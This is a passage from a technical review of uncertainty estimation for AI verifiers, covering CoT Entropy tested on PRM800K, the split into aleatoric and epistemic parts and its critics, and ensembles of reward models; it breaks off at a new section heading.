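If every value is 0.5, each critique leaves the verdict undecided, and knowing which critique the verifier wrote would not help predict the verdict. If half the values are 0.99 and half are 0.01, each critique nearly determines the verdict, but the critiques contradict one another. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the total entropy alone cannot distinguish them. Even when only one value in ten is 0.01 and the rest are 0.99, the mutual information between critique and verdict is 0.41 bits.

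When the verifier makes the same mistake in every rationale, the method detects almost nothing, however many rationales are sampled. The total entropy is 0.08 bits, the same as if the verifier were equally confident and right. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives an example from code generation. Qwen3-8B writes three programs based on the same misreading of a task, so their semantic entropy is zero. For step verifiers, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that both trained scorers and generative verifiers often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It traces this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, even within solutions that end in a wrong answer.

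Extra samples help with mistakes the model makes most of the time. If one rationale in ten would reach the opposite verdict in the long run, there is a 35% chance that ten sampled rationales all reach the same verdict. The estimated mutual information would then be close to zero, when the true value is about 0.4 bits.

### The test on PRM800K

Ye and colleagues used Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model specialised in mathematics, as the verifier. They took 150 of the 500 test questions in PRM800K, which gave them the 1,152 human-marked steps, 129 of which contained errors. They ran each uncertainty measure with five random seeds. They presented the work as a poster at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

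The verifier was weak, with an accuracy of 0.774 and an F1 of 0.400. Answering "no error" every time would have given an accuracy of 0.889. (F1 here is the usual F1 for the steps with errors, not the first-error F1 of ProcessBench.) These two averages imply that the verifier caught roughly 87 of the 129 errors and wrongly flagged about 218 of the 1,023 sound steps, so about five in six of its mistakes were false alarms. When the same model gave its verdict without a rationale, its accuracy rose to 0.838 but its F1 fell to 0.352, which corresponds to about 51 errors caught and 108 false alarms. Writing a rationale therefore made the verifier flag more steps, both sound and faulty.

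The table compares CoT Entropy with the alternatives. The ROC area measures how well the uncertainty separates wrong verdicts from right ones. The other column gives the verifier's F1 after discarding the most uncertain steps, averaged as the share of steps kept ranges from 30% to 100%. Ye and colleagues reported this as an area under a curve, which is divided here by 0.7, the width of the range, to give an average. The random baseline is then 0.40, the same as the verifier's F1 on all the steps, as it should be.

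| Uncertainty measure | ROC area | Average F1 on retained steps |
|---|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the responses, using MiniLM | 0.661 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of the responses, using NV-Embed | 0.616 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.521 | 0.40 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 | 0.38 |
| P(True) | 0.329 | 0.43 |

CoT Entropy has the highest value in both columns, but its lead in ROC area is small. The best alternative uses a small language model, MiniLM, to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats dissimilar responses as a sign of doubt. It trails by 0.019, while the standard deviations over the five runs were 0.017 for CoT Entropy and 0.029 for MiniLM. An area of 0.680 means that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one only about two times in three. The gain in F1 is more useful in practice,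 though a verifier with an F1 of 0.50 is still poor.

Two of the measures did worse than chance. Naive entropy uses the probabilities of all the words in the responses without grouping the responses by verdict, so it mixes doubt about the step with variety in phrasing. In P(True), the verifier sees its own verdict alongside ten alternatives and judges whether the verdict is true. Its area of 0.329 means uncertainty was usually higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Reversing the measure would give 0.671, slightly above MiniLM. P(True) shouldn't get credit for a reversal chosen after seeing the results, but the responses clearly contained information about which verdicts were right.

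### Do most mistakes come from lack of knowledge?

Ye and colleagues next used the total entropy and each of its two parts separately to decide which verdicts to keep. The total worked best. The epistemic part did almost as well and the aleatoric part did worse, though both beat the random baseline. They published this comparison only as a chart, without the values.

The total entropy performs best, as we'd expect when the goal is to catch any mistake, whatever its cause. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty because both contribute to errors. Ye and colleagues infer from the epistemic part's performance that most of the errors they identified come from the model's lack of knowledge and not from noise in the labels, such as disagreement among annotators.

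The chart shows F1 on the retained steps, which is a weakness because F1 ignores sound steps that the verifier rightly passes, and these make up most of the data. If we set aside 200 such steps, the verifier's F1 stays at 0.400, but its accuracy on the remaining steps falls from 0.774 to about 0.727. An uncertainty measure can therefore look harmless, or even helpful, on F1 while discarding correct verdicts. This probably happened with P(True), which beat the random baseline on F1 even though it tended to rate wrong verdicts as more certain than right ones. The ROC area for each part of the entropy would give a cleaner comparison.

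The test is also unlikely to detect label noise where it exists. If an annotator marks a valid step as an error, a good verifier will confidently accept it in all ten rationales. The verdict counts as a mistake, but both parts of the entropy are close to zero, so neither identifies it. Mistakes caused by bad labels therefore mostly drop out of the comparison, and the mistakes left in it will look like ignorance. Ye and colleagues limit their claim to the errors that the measures identify, so it is weak evidence about the verifier's errors as a whole.

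Some of the false alarms could come from a mismatch between the labels and the prompt. Ye and colleagues counted PRM800K's neutral steps as correct, including the subtly misleading ones, but they prompted the verifier to check that each step follows logically and makes reasonable observations. If the verifier flags a misleading step under that instruction, it counts as a false alarm under the converted labels, but more mathematical knowledge wouldn't fix it. Comparing the false-alarm rates on neutral and positive steps would show how much this matters.

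Researchers could test the split better by having several annotators mark each step and checking whether the aleatoric part is larger where the annotators disagree. They could also give the verifier a reference solution and check whether the epistemic part falls. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* runs the first kind of test on a split that it defines by expert disagreement instead of by rationales.

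### Ten rationales from one model

In the Bayesian theory behind the formula, mutual information measures ignorance because the model itself varies. A Bayesian starts with many possible models and weights them by how well they fit the training data. If the plausible models give different answers to a question, the data have not settled it, and more data would help. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this mutual information exists only if the model's parameters are random. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* adds that nobody has a tractable way to estimate it for models as large as language models, and uses a variance instead.

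Ye and colleagues keep the parameters fixed and vary the rationale. They treat the rationales as competing hypotheses and weight them by their sampled frequencies. But these frequencies measure how often one model generates each kind of critique, which depends partly on the sampling temperature. At a lower temperature, the verifier would generate the same critique more often and the mutual information would usually fall, although the information in its parameters would be the same.

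Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, use the labels the opposite way. They call the entropy over meanings for a single given model aleatoric. Their epistemic part is the expected divergence between that model and the other models that are plausible given the training data, which they describe as particularly hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. For a verifier whose rationales split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01, the whole bit of entropy is aleatoric under their definitions and the epistemic part is unknown, whereas Ye and colleagues would call 0.92 of that bit epistemic.

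For mathematics, Ye and colleagues can reasonably call disagreement among the rationales epistemic, but the same reasoning applies to the part of the entropy they call aleatoric. If the problem and the marking standard are fully stated, any uncertainty about whether a step is valid comes from a lack of knowledge. Disagreement among the rationales is a sign of that uncertainty, though not a Bayesian measure of it. But if a verifier ends every critique of a fully stated problem at 0.5, its uncertainty also comes from a lack of knowledge, and Ye and colleagues would call it aleatoric.

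### When the verdict follows from the rationale

A more basic problem is that a rationale usually argues for a verdict. Once the verifier has written "the division loses the solution x = 0, so the step is invalid", the probability of "yes, there is an error" will be close to 1. The entropy that remains once the rationale is fixed is therefore close to zero, whatever made the verifier unsure to begin with. Nearly all the uncertainty ends up in the mutual information, the epistemic part, which will predict mistakes almost as well as the total because the two are almost equal. This is an argument about how the method works, and nobody appears to have tested it directly on checking mathematical steps.

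In the word problem where x is the side of a square, markers disagree about whether the reasoner must say that x is not zero. If the verifier applies the strict standard in five of its ten rationales and the lenient one in the rest, five will end at 0.01 and five at 0.99. The formula counts 0.92 bits of the resulting uncertainty as epistemic, although the cause is an unsettled standard that a more knowledgeable verifier would still face. In another case, a step cites a theorem whose conditions the verifier can't remember, and it ends every rationale by saying so and giving a verdict of 0.5. The formula counts all of this uncertainty as aleatoric, although looking up the theorem would remove it.

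The clearest evidence that verdicts follow from rationales comes from fact-checking. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked language models to judge whether a set of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. The models had to write their reasoning before their verdict, as in the prompt that Ye and colleagues used. Xu measured the probability of the verdict in 279 responses, apparently all from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The median was 1.000 and the minimum was 0.99998, which leaves less than 0.001 bits of entropy in the verdict.

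These probabilities are also a poor guide to whether the evidence was one-sided. In 57 of the responses, the model chose "supports" or "refutes" where the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among its twenty most likely next words. Xu could not establish whether gpt-oss-120b had detected the conflict, because its answers to a separate question about it were too unreliable. Two other models gave usable answers, and in most cases they could identify a conflict that their verdicts did not reflect. GPT-5.6 Terra made this kind of mistake on 44 claims, and when Xu showed it the same evidence in a fresh conversation, it identified both supporting and refuting material for 29 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45.

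Other studies find the same tendency, though not always to the same degree. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of a judge's verdict with and without a written explanation. The explanation narrowed the spread in all twelve comparisons they report. When GPT-4o had to say which of two responses was better, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on one benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, so the smaller model's verdicts remained quite uncertain even with an explanation. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), which trains verifiers to write long critiques of mathematical solutions, also notes that the verifiers' scores can cluster near 0 and 1.

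The effect depends on how developers trained the model. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested models on questions about images, including whether a picture contains a certain object. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, the entropy of the answer separated false from true "yes" answers with a ROC area of 0.899. For the version that reasons first, the area was 0.492, no better than guessing. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking also reasons first, but its area was 0.716. Each model gave only 34 to 51 false "yes" answers, and the tests always used the model's most likely text, so the exact values are uncertain.

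*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment with a related Qwen model that suggests a mechanism. The model reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier reasoning still in its context. After one round, its apparent confidence in the answer rose to nearly 100%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning can have this effect without containing the answer word for word, as long as it converges on a conclusion.

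In the experiment on PRM800K, Ye and colleagues also tried a discrete version of CoT Entropy, which counts the verdicts and ignores their probabilities. It did worse than the original version. The two would have given the same result if every probability had been exactly 0 or 1, so the probabilities after the rationales did carry some information, as Ye and colleagues argue.

The verdict probabilities may have improved the ranking without carrying much doubt. With ten verdicts, the discrete entropy can take only six values, from unanimous to five against five, so many steps tie. Even tiny differences in probability, such as 0.999 against 0.99999, can break these ties and improve the ranking. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes a similar point about single verdicts, which discard most of the ranking information in the probabilities. To show how much doubt the probabilities carried, someone would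 have to publish the average size of each part of the entropy in bits.

### Where the rationale ends

The size of each part also depends on how much of the rationale we count. Suppose a verifier is equally likely to pass or fail a step before it writes anything. After the first sentence of its critique, the chance that it will pass the step is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the other half. By the end of the critique, the chances are 0.99 and 0.01.

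| Text counted as the rationale | Total | "Aleatoric" part | "Epistemic" part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First sentence | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Whole critique | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The verifier, the step and the total entropy are the same in every row. Counting more text as part of the rationale can only move uncertainty from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part, because additional text never reduces the information a rationale carries about the verdict. If we counted the verdict as the last word of the rationale, all the uncertainty would be epistemic.

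Verifiers that reason at length before answering should be close to this extreme. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models, when solving problems, produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. If verifiers behave the same way, the verdict is settled long before CoT Entropy measures its probability. The total entropy can still be informative, because different runs may reach different verdicts, but it reflects little more than how many runs reached each verdict.

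### The reasoner is outside the formula

Both parts measure the verifier's uncertainty, not how likely the reasoner is to reach the right answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same confusion when developers use a second model to score a text because they can't see the first model's probabilities. The resulting entropy measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, not that of the model that wrote it.

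In their experiment, Ye and colleagues make the separation stricter still by prompting the verifier to judge only the move from the previous step to the next one, and not to penalise a step for leaving something until later. A valid first step on a very hard problem should therefore get ten confident rationales and a CoT Entropy near zero, even if the reasoner will almost certainly fail. Conversely, the verifier's rationales may disagree about an obscure but correct piece of algebra in a solution that the reasoner will finish correctly every time.

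### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the split, with either the original model or a newer one. The results for CoT Entropy therefore rest on one verifier from 2024 and 150 questions from a dataset that labs have widely used for training. Today's verifiers make fewer mistakes on problems of this difficulty, so a repeat would need harder problems, such as those in Hard2Verify, to produce enough wrong verdicts to study. It would also take a lot of compute. Solutions in the original test averaged 7.7 steps, so sampling ten rationales per step required about 77 critiques per solution, and a reasoning model's critiques can be many times longer than the short ones that Ye and colleagues requested.

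More recent methods have mostly tried to improve the verifier's confidence score instead of splitting the entropy. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the verifier reads two candidate solutions, reasons about them and rates each from 0 to 10. Training rewards ratings that match the true outcomes and heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a middling rating indicates doubt. This avoids the problem of a yes/no probability that is always near 0 or 1, because the verifier can give a 6 even after a decisive-sounding critique. But the rating does not show whether the doubt comes from the solution, the standard or the verifier, and it applies to a whole solution, not individual steps.

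*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a step verifier to output two numbers, an estimate of the success probability and a measure of how reliable that estimate is. Singal's results suggest another possible signal, the average entropy of the words in the model's reasoning. It separated false from true "yes" answers with an area under the curve of 0.647 for the Qwen thinking model and 0.759 for the GLM model, better than the entropy of the answer for both models. It needs only one run, compared with ten for CoT Entropy. For a step verifier, though, it would have the same weakness as naive entropy, because it can be high when the wording of a critique is uncertain but the verdict is not.

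## Disagreement among several verifiers as a measure of ignorance

Ye and colleagues varied a verifier's rationales, but in the Bayesian theory behind their formula, the model varies. Training several verifiers on the same labels and comparing their scores approximates that theory more closely. Where the labels don't settle a question, the verifiers' answers will differ because each depends on chance aspects of training, such as the verifier's starting weights.

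Disagreement can reveal only the ignorance that the verifiers don't share. If they all make the same mistake about a step, they agree, and the step looks settled. How useful an ensemble (a group of verifiers) is therefore depends on how its members differ.

### What the members have in common

The most thorough method is to train each member separately, with its own random seed and sometimes its own resample of the data, but this takes a lot of computing time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) built a reward model from the 2024 model Gemma-2B-IT. A reward model scores a whole answer by how much people would prefer it. Training theirs took 51 hours on four graphics cards, so ten separate models would have taken about three weeks. Instead, they trained ten output heads, small final layers that each turn the model's internal representation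 of a text into a score, on top of the one model in 7 hours.

Several other methods also save computation. With LoRA adapters, each member of the ensemble gets its own small set of extra weights, added throughout a shared frozen model. Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained model and switches off a different random set of units on each run. A Laplace approximation fits one set of weights and then treats nearby settings as plausible too, over a wider range when the fit worsens more slowly as the weights move.

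| Method | What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | Random seed, sometimes the sample of data | Usually the pretrained model and the source of labels |
| LoRA adapters | Small added weights throughout the model | The pretrained weights |
| Several output heads | The final layer or layers | Everything below the heads |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are switched off | One set of trained weights |
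| Laplace approximation on a linear head | The weights of that head | Everything below it, and a single best fit |

Heads on one model share a representation, so they can differ only in how they map it to a score. If that representation contains no trace of the lost solution x = 0, every head will score the earlier step "Divide by x, so x = 5" much as it would a valid one, and adding more heads will not help.

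Training the members separately has limited benefit when they start from the same pretrained model, because they begin with the same gaps in their knowledge. Models from different companies don't share weights, but they can still make the same mistakes. In the test of 200 labelled proofs described earlier, three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs, although some of those labels may have been wrong.

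The verifiers in an ensemble also learn from the same labels. If those labels came from counting how many continuations reach the correct answer, every verifier would give a high score to dividing an equation by x when the question asks for the sum of the solutions. The step is invalid because it can lose the solution x = 0, but losing that solution doesn't change the sum.

### Four methods compared

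Researchers have studied ensembles of step verifiers less closely than reward models that score whole answers. Both experiments described next, *RewardUQ* and Banerjee and colleagues' work with ten trained heads, use whole-answer reward models, so their figures don't transfer directly to step-by-step checking.

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: 20 small neural networks used as output heads, 8 LoRA adapters, 20 random dropout patterns, and a linear head with a Laplace approximation. The reward models learn from pairs of answers in which annotators preferred one to the other. Each method gives an answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap.

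To rank the methods, the team combined accuracy and confidence in one score. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that are confident. The score is

RS = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose a reward model ranks 100 pairs and gets 80 right. It is confident on 40 of the 80 it gets right and on 4 of the 20 it gets wrong, so its score is 40/84 − 4/36, or 0.37. If the members of the ensemble agreed on more of their mistakes, so that 12 of the wrong predictions were confident, the score would drop to 0.14.

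The score has a weakness as a test of uncertainty because it can favor a reward model that reports none. A model that is right on the same 80 pairs but confident in every prediction gets 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40, which beats the first model. Yet the first model's uncertainty is informative, since it is confident on half of its right predictions and only a fifth of its wrong ones. The team first required reasonable calibration when choosing settings for each method, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. A high rank is therefore only weak evidence that a method detects where the reward model is ignorant.

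The team tested Qwen3 models from 2025, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the RewardBench benchmark. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the 20 small networks beat it with UltraFeedback as the training data. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the shared representation fixed did much better when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from an ordinary Qwen3 model, they fell behind LoRA and dropout, which also adjust the layers below the head. We would expect this if heads can only disagree about what the representation contains.

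Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the paper attributes to their overconfidence. If that is right, using a larger model won't by itself make an ensemble's uncertainty estimates more reliable.

*RewardUQ* measures calibration by checking whether the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability hold. For two representative models, the average violation was below 0.01. But this measure counts only violations, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would have zero error despite being uninformative.

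The winning method in most settings isn't really an ensemble, and its uncertainty doesn't measure disagreement about the labels. Write z for the representation of an answer. The uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is a constant. (The full approximation gives each pair a weight, which the team left out to save computation.) Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged. If annotators had made the opposite choice on every pair, the reward would change sign but the uncertainty would stay the same for a given λ. So u measures how unlike the training comparisons an answer is. It will be high for unfamiliar text and low for familiar text, even if the annotators contradicted one another about it.

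A measure of ignorance should arguably rise when a step is unfamiliar. But dividing by x is among the most familiar moves in algebra, so a verifier whose uncertainty depends only on unfamiliarity would probably assign it little uncertainty, even when x could be zero.

### Ten heads on one frozen model

Banerjee and colleagues wanted to know how much reward models trained on the same data disagree about the same answer. In their opening example, ten models give widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. The ten models, which they call independently trained, are linear heads on one Gemma model. The team first trained the whole model with a single head, then froze everything below the head, attached nine more heads and trained only the ten heads.

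The paper reports the variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer in four parts of RewardBench. The text gives a range of 3 to 14, but a caption puts the highest values at about 10. The median was above 3.8 in every part. A variance of 3.8 is a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. When one answer leads another by 2 points, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time, so disagreement of this size could matter a great deal.

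Some of the variance between heads may not matter, because reward scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score from one head raises the variance without changing that head's preferences. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also looked at the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which varied substantially between heads too. They conclude that the heads have learned different preferences, but heads can also differ in scale. If one head scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one and another scores it 5 points higher, the variance of the gap is large although both heads prefer the same answer. Counting how often the heads chose different answers would be a better test.

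It is also unclear how much of the disagreement reflects gaps in the data. For a linear head on a fixed representation, the training loss has a single minimum, so ten heads trained to convergence on the same data should end up with nearly the same weights. They would then almost agree, even where the data provide little evidence. Banerjee and colleagues trained their heads for only half a pass through the data, so much of the variance probably comes from the heads' different starting weights.

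*RewardUQ* has a better way to keep its 20 small networks different from one another. The training loss can include a penalty that pulls each network towards its own random starting weights. Where the data have a strong effect, they outweigh the penalty and the networks converge. Elsewhere the networks stay near their starting points and disagree. Their disagreement therefore depends on what the data leave undetermined, as it must if an ensemble is to measure ignorance.

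Banerjee and colleagues also used the variance in training a small language model, GPT-2. They penalised changes from the original model more heavily for answers on which the heads disagreed. Over 80 training runs with each method, the share of trained models that did worse than the original fell from 29% to 5%, with no significant change in the average reward. This could be because the disagreement is informative, but a uniformly stronger penalty might have made the results just as stable. The new method multiplies the usual penalty by the variance, so if the variance during training was similar to the 3 or more measured on RewardBench, the penalty was at least three times as strong almost everywhere. The experiment needed a control with a uniformly stronger penalty.

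In other experiments in the same paper, the variance comes from prompting a language model to estimate how much people's opinions of a text would vary. This variance reflects disagreement among people rather than ignorance in the reward model, but the training method treats the two the same way.

A step verifier avoids one difficulty with these scores. Its labels mark whether a step is correct, so a score of 0.5 means the same for every member, and an arbitrary constant can't inflate the disagreement.

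### Conflict and ignorance

Researchers usually measure ignorance from an ensemble's scores with the entropy formula that Ye and colleagues used, replacing rationales with ensemble members. Mutual information is again the epistemic part and average entropy the aleatoric part. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but deny that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty or that average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

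Wimmer and colleagues' main example is someone who knows nothing about the probability of a yes/no outcome. A standard way to represent this is to spread belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. The total entropy is then 1 bit, of which mutual information is only 0.28 bits and average entropy is 0.72, though we might expect all of it to be epistemic. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the belief is on a probability of exactly 0 and half on exactly 1, even though someone with that belief knows that the outcome is not a matter of chance. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

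Mutual information can change when a belief distribution shifts without becoming wider. For example, it is higher for a uniform distribution over probabilities from 0.45 to 0.85 than for one from 0.3 to 0.7.

Replacing entropy with variance deals with the second complaint but not the first. The total variance of the verdict also splits into two parts, and the epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.013 for both spreads in the second complaint. However, the epistemic variance is 0.083 for belief spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.25 for belief split equally between 0 and 1, so the person who knows nothing still appears less ignorant.

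If a mathematics problem and the marking standard are fully stated, each step is either valid or invalid, and we know this before checking it. Belief split evenly between 0 and 1 is then the right way to represent complete ignorance, and mutual information correctly gives it the full 1 bit. This argument doesn't extend to success probability, because a reasoner's chance of succeeding from a given prefix can be anything from 0 to 1.

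Even for step correctness, the reply depends on each ensemble member scoring a step 0 or 1, which trained verifiers don't have to do. Ten verifiers that all lack the theorem a step relies on may all give the step 0.5. The formula then classes their ignorance as aleatoric, as it does when every rationale from one verifier ends undecided.

### Irreducible uncertainty that more data reduces

A second objection is that more training could reduce the average entropy, which is supposed to be irreducible. If training moved all ten undecided verifiers from 0.5 to 0.99, their average entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.08.

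Wimmer and colleagues observed this in practice when they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets, using ten-member ensembles and Laplace approximations. In three of the four cases, the supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty fell as the training data grew. The noise in the images was the same throughout, so a measure of it should have stayed constant.

The split also depended on the method. When classifiers trained on pictures of rectangles were given irregular polygons for the first time, their uncertainty should have been mainly epistemic. The Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic part, while the ensemble raised both the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Total uncertainty under Laplace was also about five times as large as under the ensemble. A developer who acted on the split would therefore have reached different conclusions from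 the same pictures, depending on the method.

Wimmer and colleagues argue that it may be a mistake to treat total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any learning, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. On their account, the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

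*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes the problem as one of estimation. People want to know how much of the model's uncertainty would remain after unlimited new data and how much would disappear. The answer depends on assumptions about what the new data would be like and how the model would learn from them. With finite data, the average entropy and the mutual information are only estimates of these two quantities, and they can be far off.

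The paper also offers the best defence of mutual information, which is that mutual information can help choose which example to label next even when it poorly estimates the long-run reduction in uncertainty. This is because it approximates how much one more observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. ActPRM, a method for training step verifiers, uses an ensemble to choose which examples to label, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether the remaining uncertainty is irreducible.

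The paper replaces the entropy formula with a definition of uncertainty as the lowest expected loss from acting on current beliefs. Suppose accepting an invalid step carries a loss of 5 and rejecting a valid one a loss of 1. If the step is valid with probability p, the expected loss is 5(1 − p) for accepting and p for rejecting. The uncertainty is the smaller of the two, which is highest at p = 5/6, where it is 0.83. At p = 0.5, where entropy peaks, the uncertainty is only 0.5, because rejecting the step is clearly the better choice. Different losses would move the peak. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which new information should lower the expected loss, whether or not one calls that part epistemic.

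### Do the two estimates come apart?

A biased estimate can still be useful if it rises and falls with the quantity it is meant to measure. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the two parts at least vary separately. They applied the entropy formula to image classifiers, using twelve methods for producing a spread of predictions, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and several heads on a shared model.

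The aleatoric and epistemic parts gave nearly the same information. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between them was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means that both parts put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some of the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty may come from the data. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a classifier is trained on fewer of them and should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the disagreement among human annotators with the classifiers' epistemic uncertainty, and estimated that this effect could cause a correlation of at most 0.45, which leaves most of the observed correlation unexplained.

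Some of the remaining agreement between the two parts follows from arithmetic. Neither part can exceed the total entropy, so both must be small when an ensemble is confident about an image. If a test set contains many easy images, the two parts will be similar on most of them, even if they differ on the hard ones. Step verifiers would have the same problem, since most steps in a typical solution are sound and easy to check. A fairer test would compare the two parts among cases with similar total entropy.

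Separate estimators did better than the formula. One method, named after the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's representation lies from those of the training images. It was the best at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to disagreement among annotators. Its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier was 0.15. However, the team had trained it on corruptions of the severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one level more severe.

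The uncertainty of the linear head in *RewardUQ* has a similar mathematical form to this distance. A developer of step verifiers could therefore try the same pairing, using a distance to represent unfamiliarity and an estimate of expert disagreement to represent an unsettled standard. Familiar mistakes, like dividing by x, would still need another check.

The benchmark also shows that an ensemble's good performance isn't evidence that the formula works. The model with several heads on a shared base was the best of the twelve methods at detecting corrupted images when the team used the most effective summary of its predictions. When they used the formula's epistemic part instead, its performance dropped to that of a single ordinary classifier.

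### When the question is ambiguous

Language models raise a further difficulty because the questions put to them are often ambiguous. A preprint by Tomov and colleagues, cited in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), is titled *The Illusion of Certainty: Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs Fails under Ambiguity*. Citing earlier work, *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, notes that measures of total uncertainty become much less reliable when a question is ambiguous.

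As with the ambiguous GSM8K question, a model that can correctly answer each interpretation may spread its predictions as widely as one that can't answer any of them.

In theory, an ensemble can still separate ambiguity from ignorance. If all its members have learned the same mix of two answers, the mutual information will be zero and the average entropy high. But this requires each member to represent both readings. If half the members settle on one reading and half on the other, the formula counts the ambiguity as ignorance, as it does when rationales apply different marking standards. Further training on the same labels might not make such members agree.

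One reply is to measure ambiguity separately and use it to interpret the uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds information about a question's ambiguity to several uncertainty measures, and reports that this improved error prediction for every model, dataset and measure tested. The experiments covered only questions that models answered from memory, and some of the methods needed training examples labelled for ambiguity. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) presents ShaQ, a method that generally separated ambiguous from clear questions better than the alternatives, including in tests with GPT-5.4 mini.

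*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that looking at answers is the wrong way to detect ambiguity. A model can give different answers to two phrasings of the same interpretation, which makes a clear question look ambiguous, and it can give the same answer under two different interpretations, which hides a real ambiguity. The paper instead compares the possible interpretations without answering the question. This method detected ambiguity better while generating far less text.

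The second of these errors is harmless for a step verifier. If a step is valid on both readings of a problem, the verdict is the same and nobody needs to ask which reading the author meant. The first is a concern because it would lead people to clarify a problem that was already clear.

### The error an ensemble cannot calculate

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, answer the critics by deriving the two parts of the uncertainty from a chosen penalty for bad predictions, instead of defining them directly. A logarithmic penalty leads to mutual information and average entropy, while other penalties lead to other measures, including variances. On this view, two measures can rank cases differently by uncertainty without contradicting each other, because they are derived from different penalties.

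This explains where the measures come from, but it doesn't meet the objection that mutual information is low when every member is undecided. Its more useful result for verifiers is a third term. Write p for the true distribution of verdicts and q̄ for the average prediction of the ensemble. With the logarithmic penalty,

expected loss = K(q̄ ‖ p) + mutual information + average entropy,

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q̄ is from p. The expected loss is high when the ensemble puts a lot of probability on verdicts that are unlikely to be true.

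Suppose 99 of 100 experts would mark a step invalid, but every member of an ensemble gives it a 0.99 probability of being valid. The mutual information is zero because the members all give the same probability, and their average entropy is only 0.08 bits because that probability is close to 1. The remaining term is 6.50 bits, nearly all of the 6.58-bit total. The ensemble's scores are enough to calculate the two small terms, but calculating the large one also requires the experts' judgments of the step.

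## The reasoner's chance of success and the reliability of the verifier's estimate

Researchers can check a verifier's estimate of success probability by having the reasoner finish the solution many times, which is easier than getting an expert's verdict. They can also train the verifier to report how wrong its estimate might be.

The verifier needs this second number because an estimate of 0.5 is ambiguous. The verifier may be confident that the reasoner succeeds from this prefix half the time, or it may be unable to distinguish a true rate of 0.1 from one of 0.9.

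### One score for every reasoner

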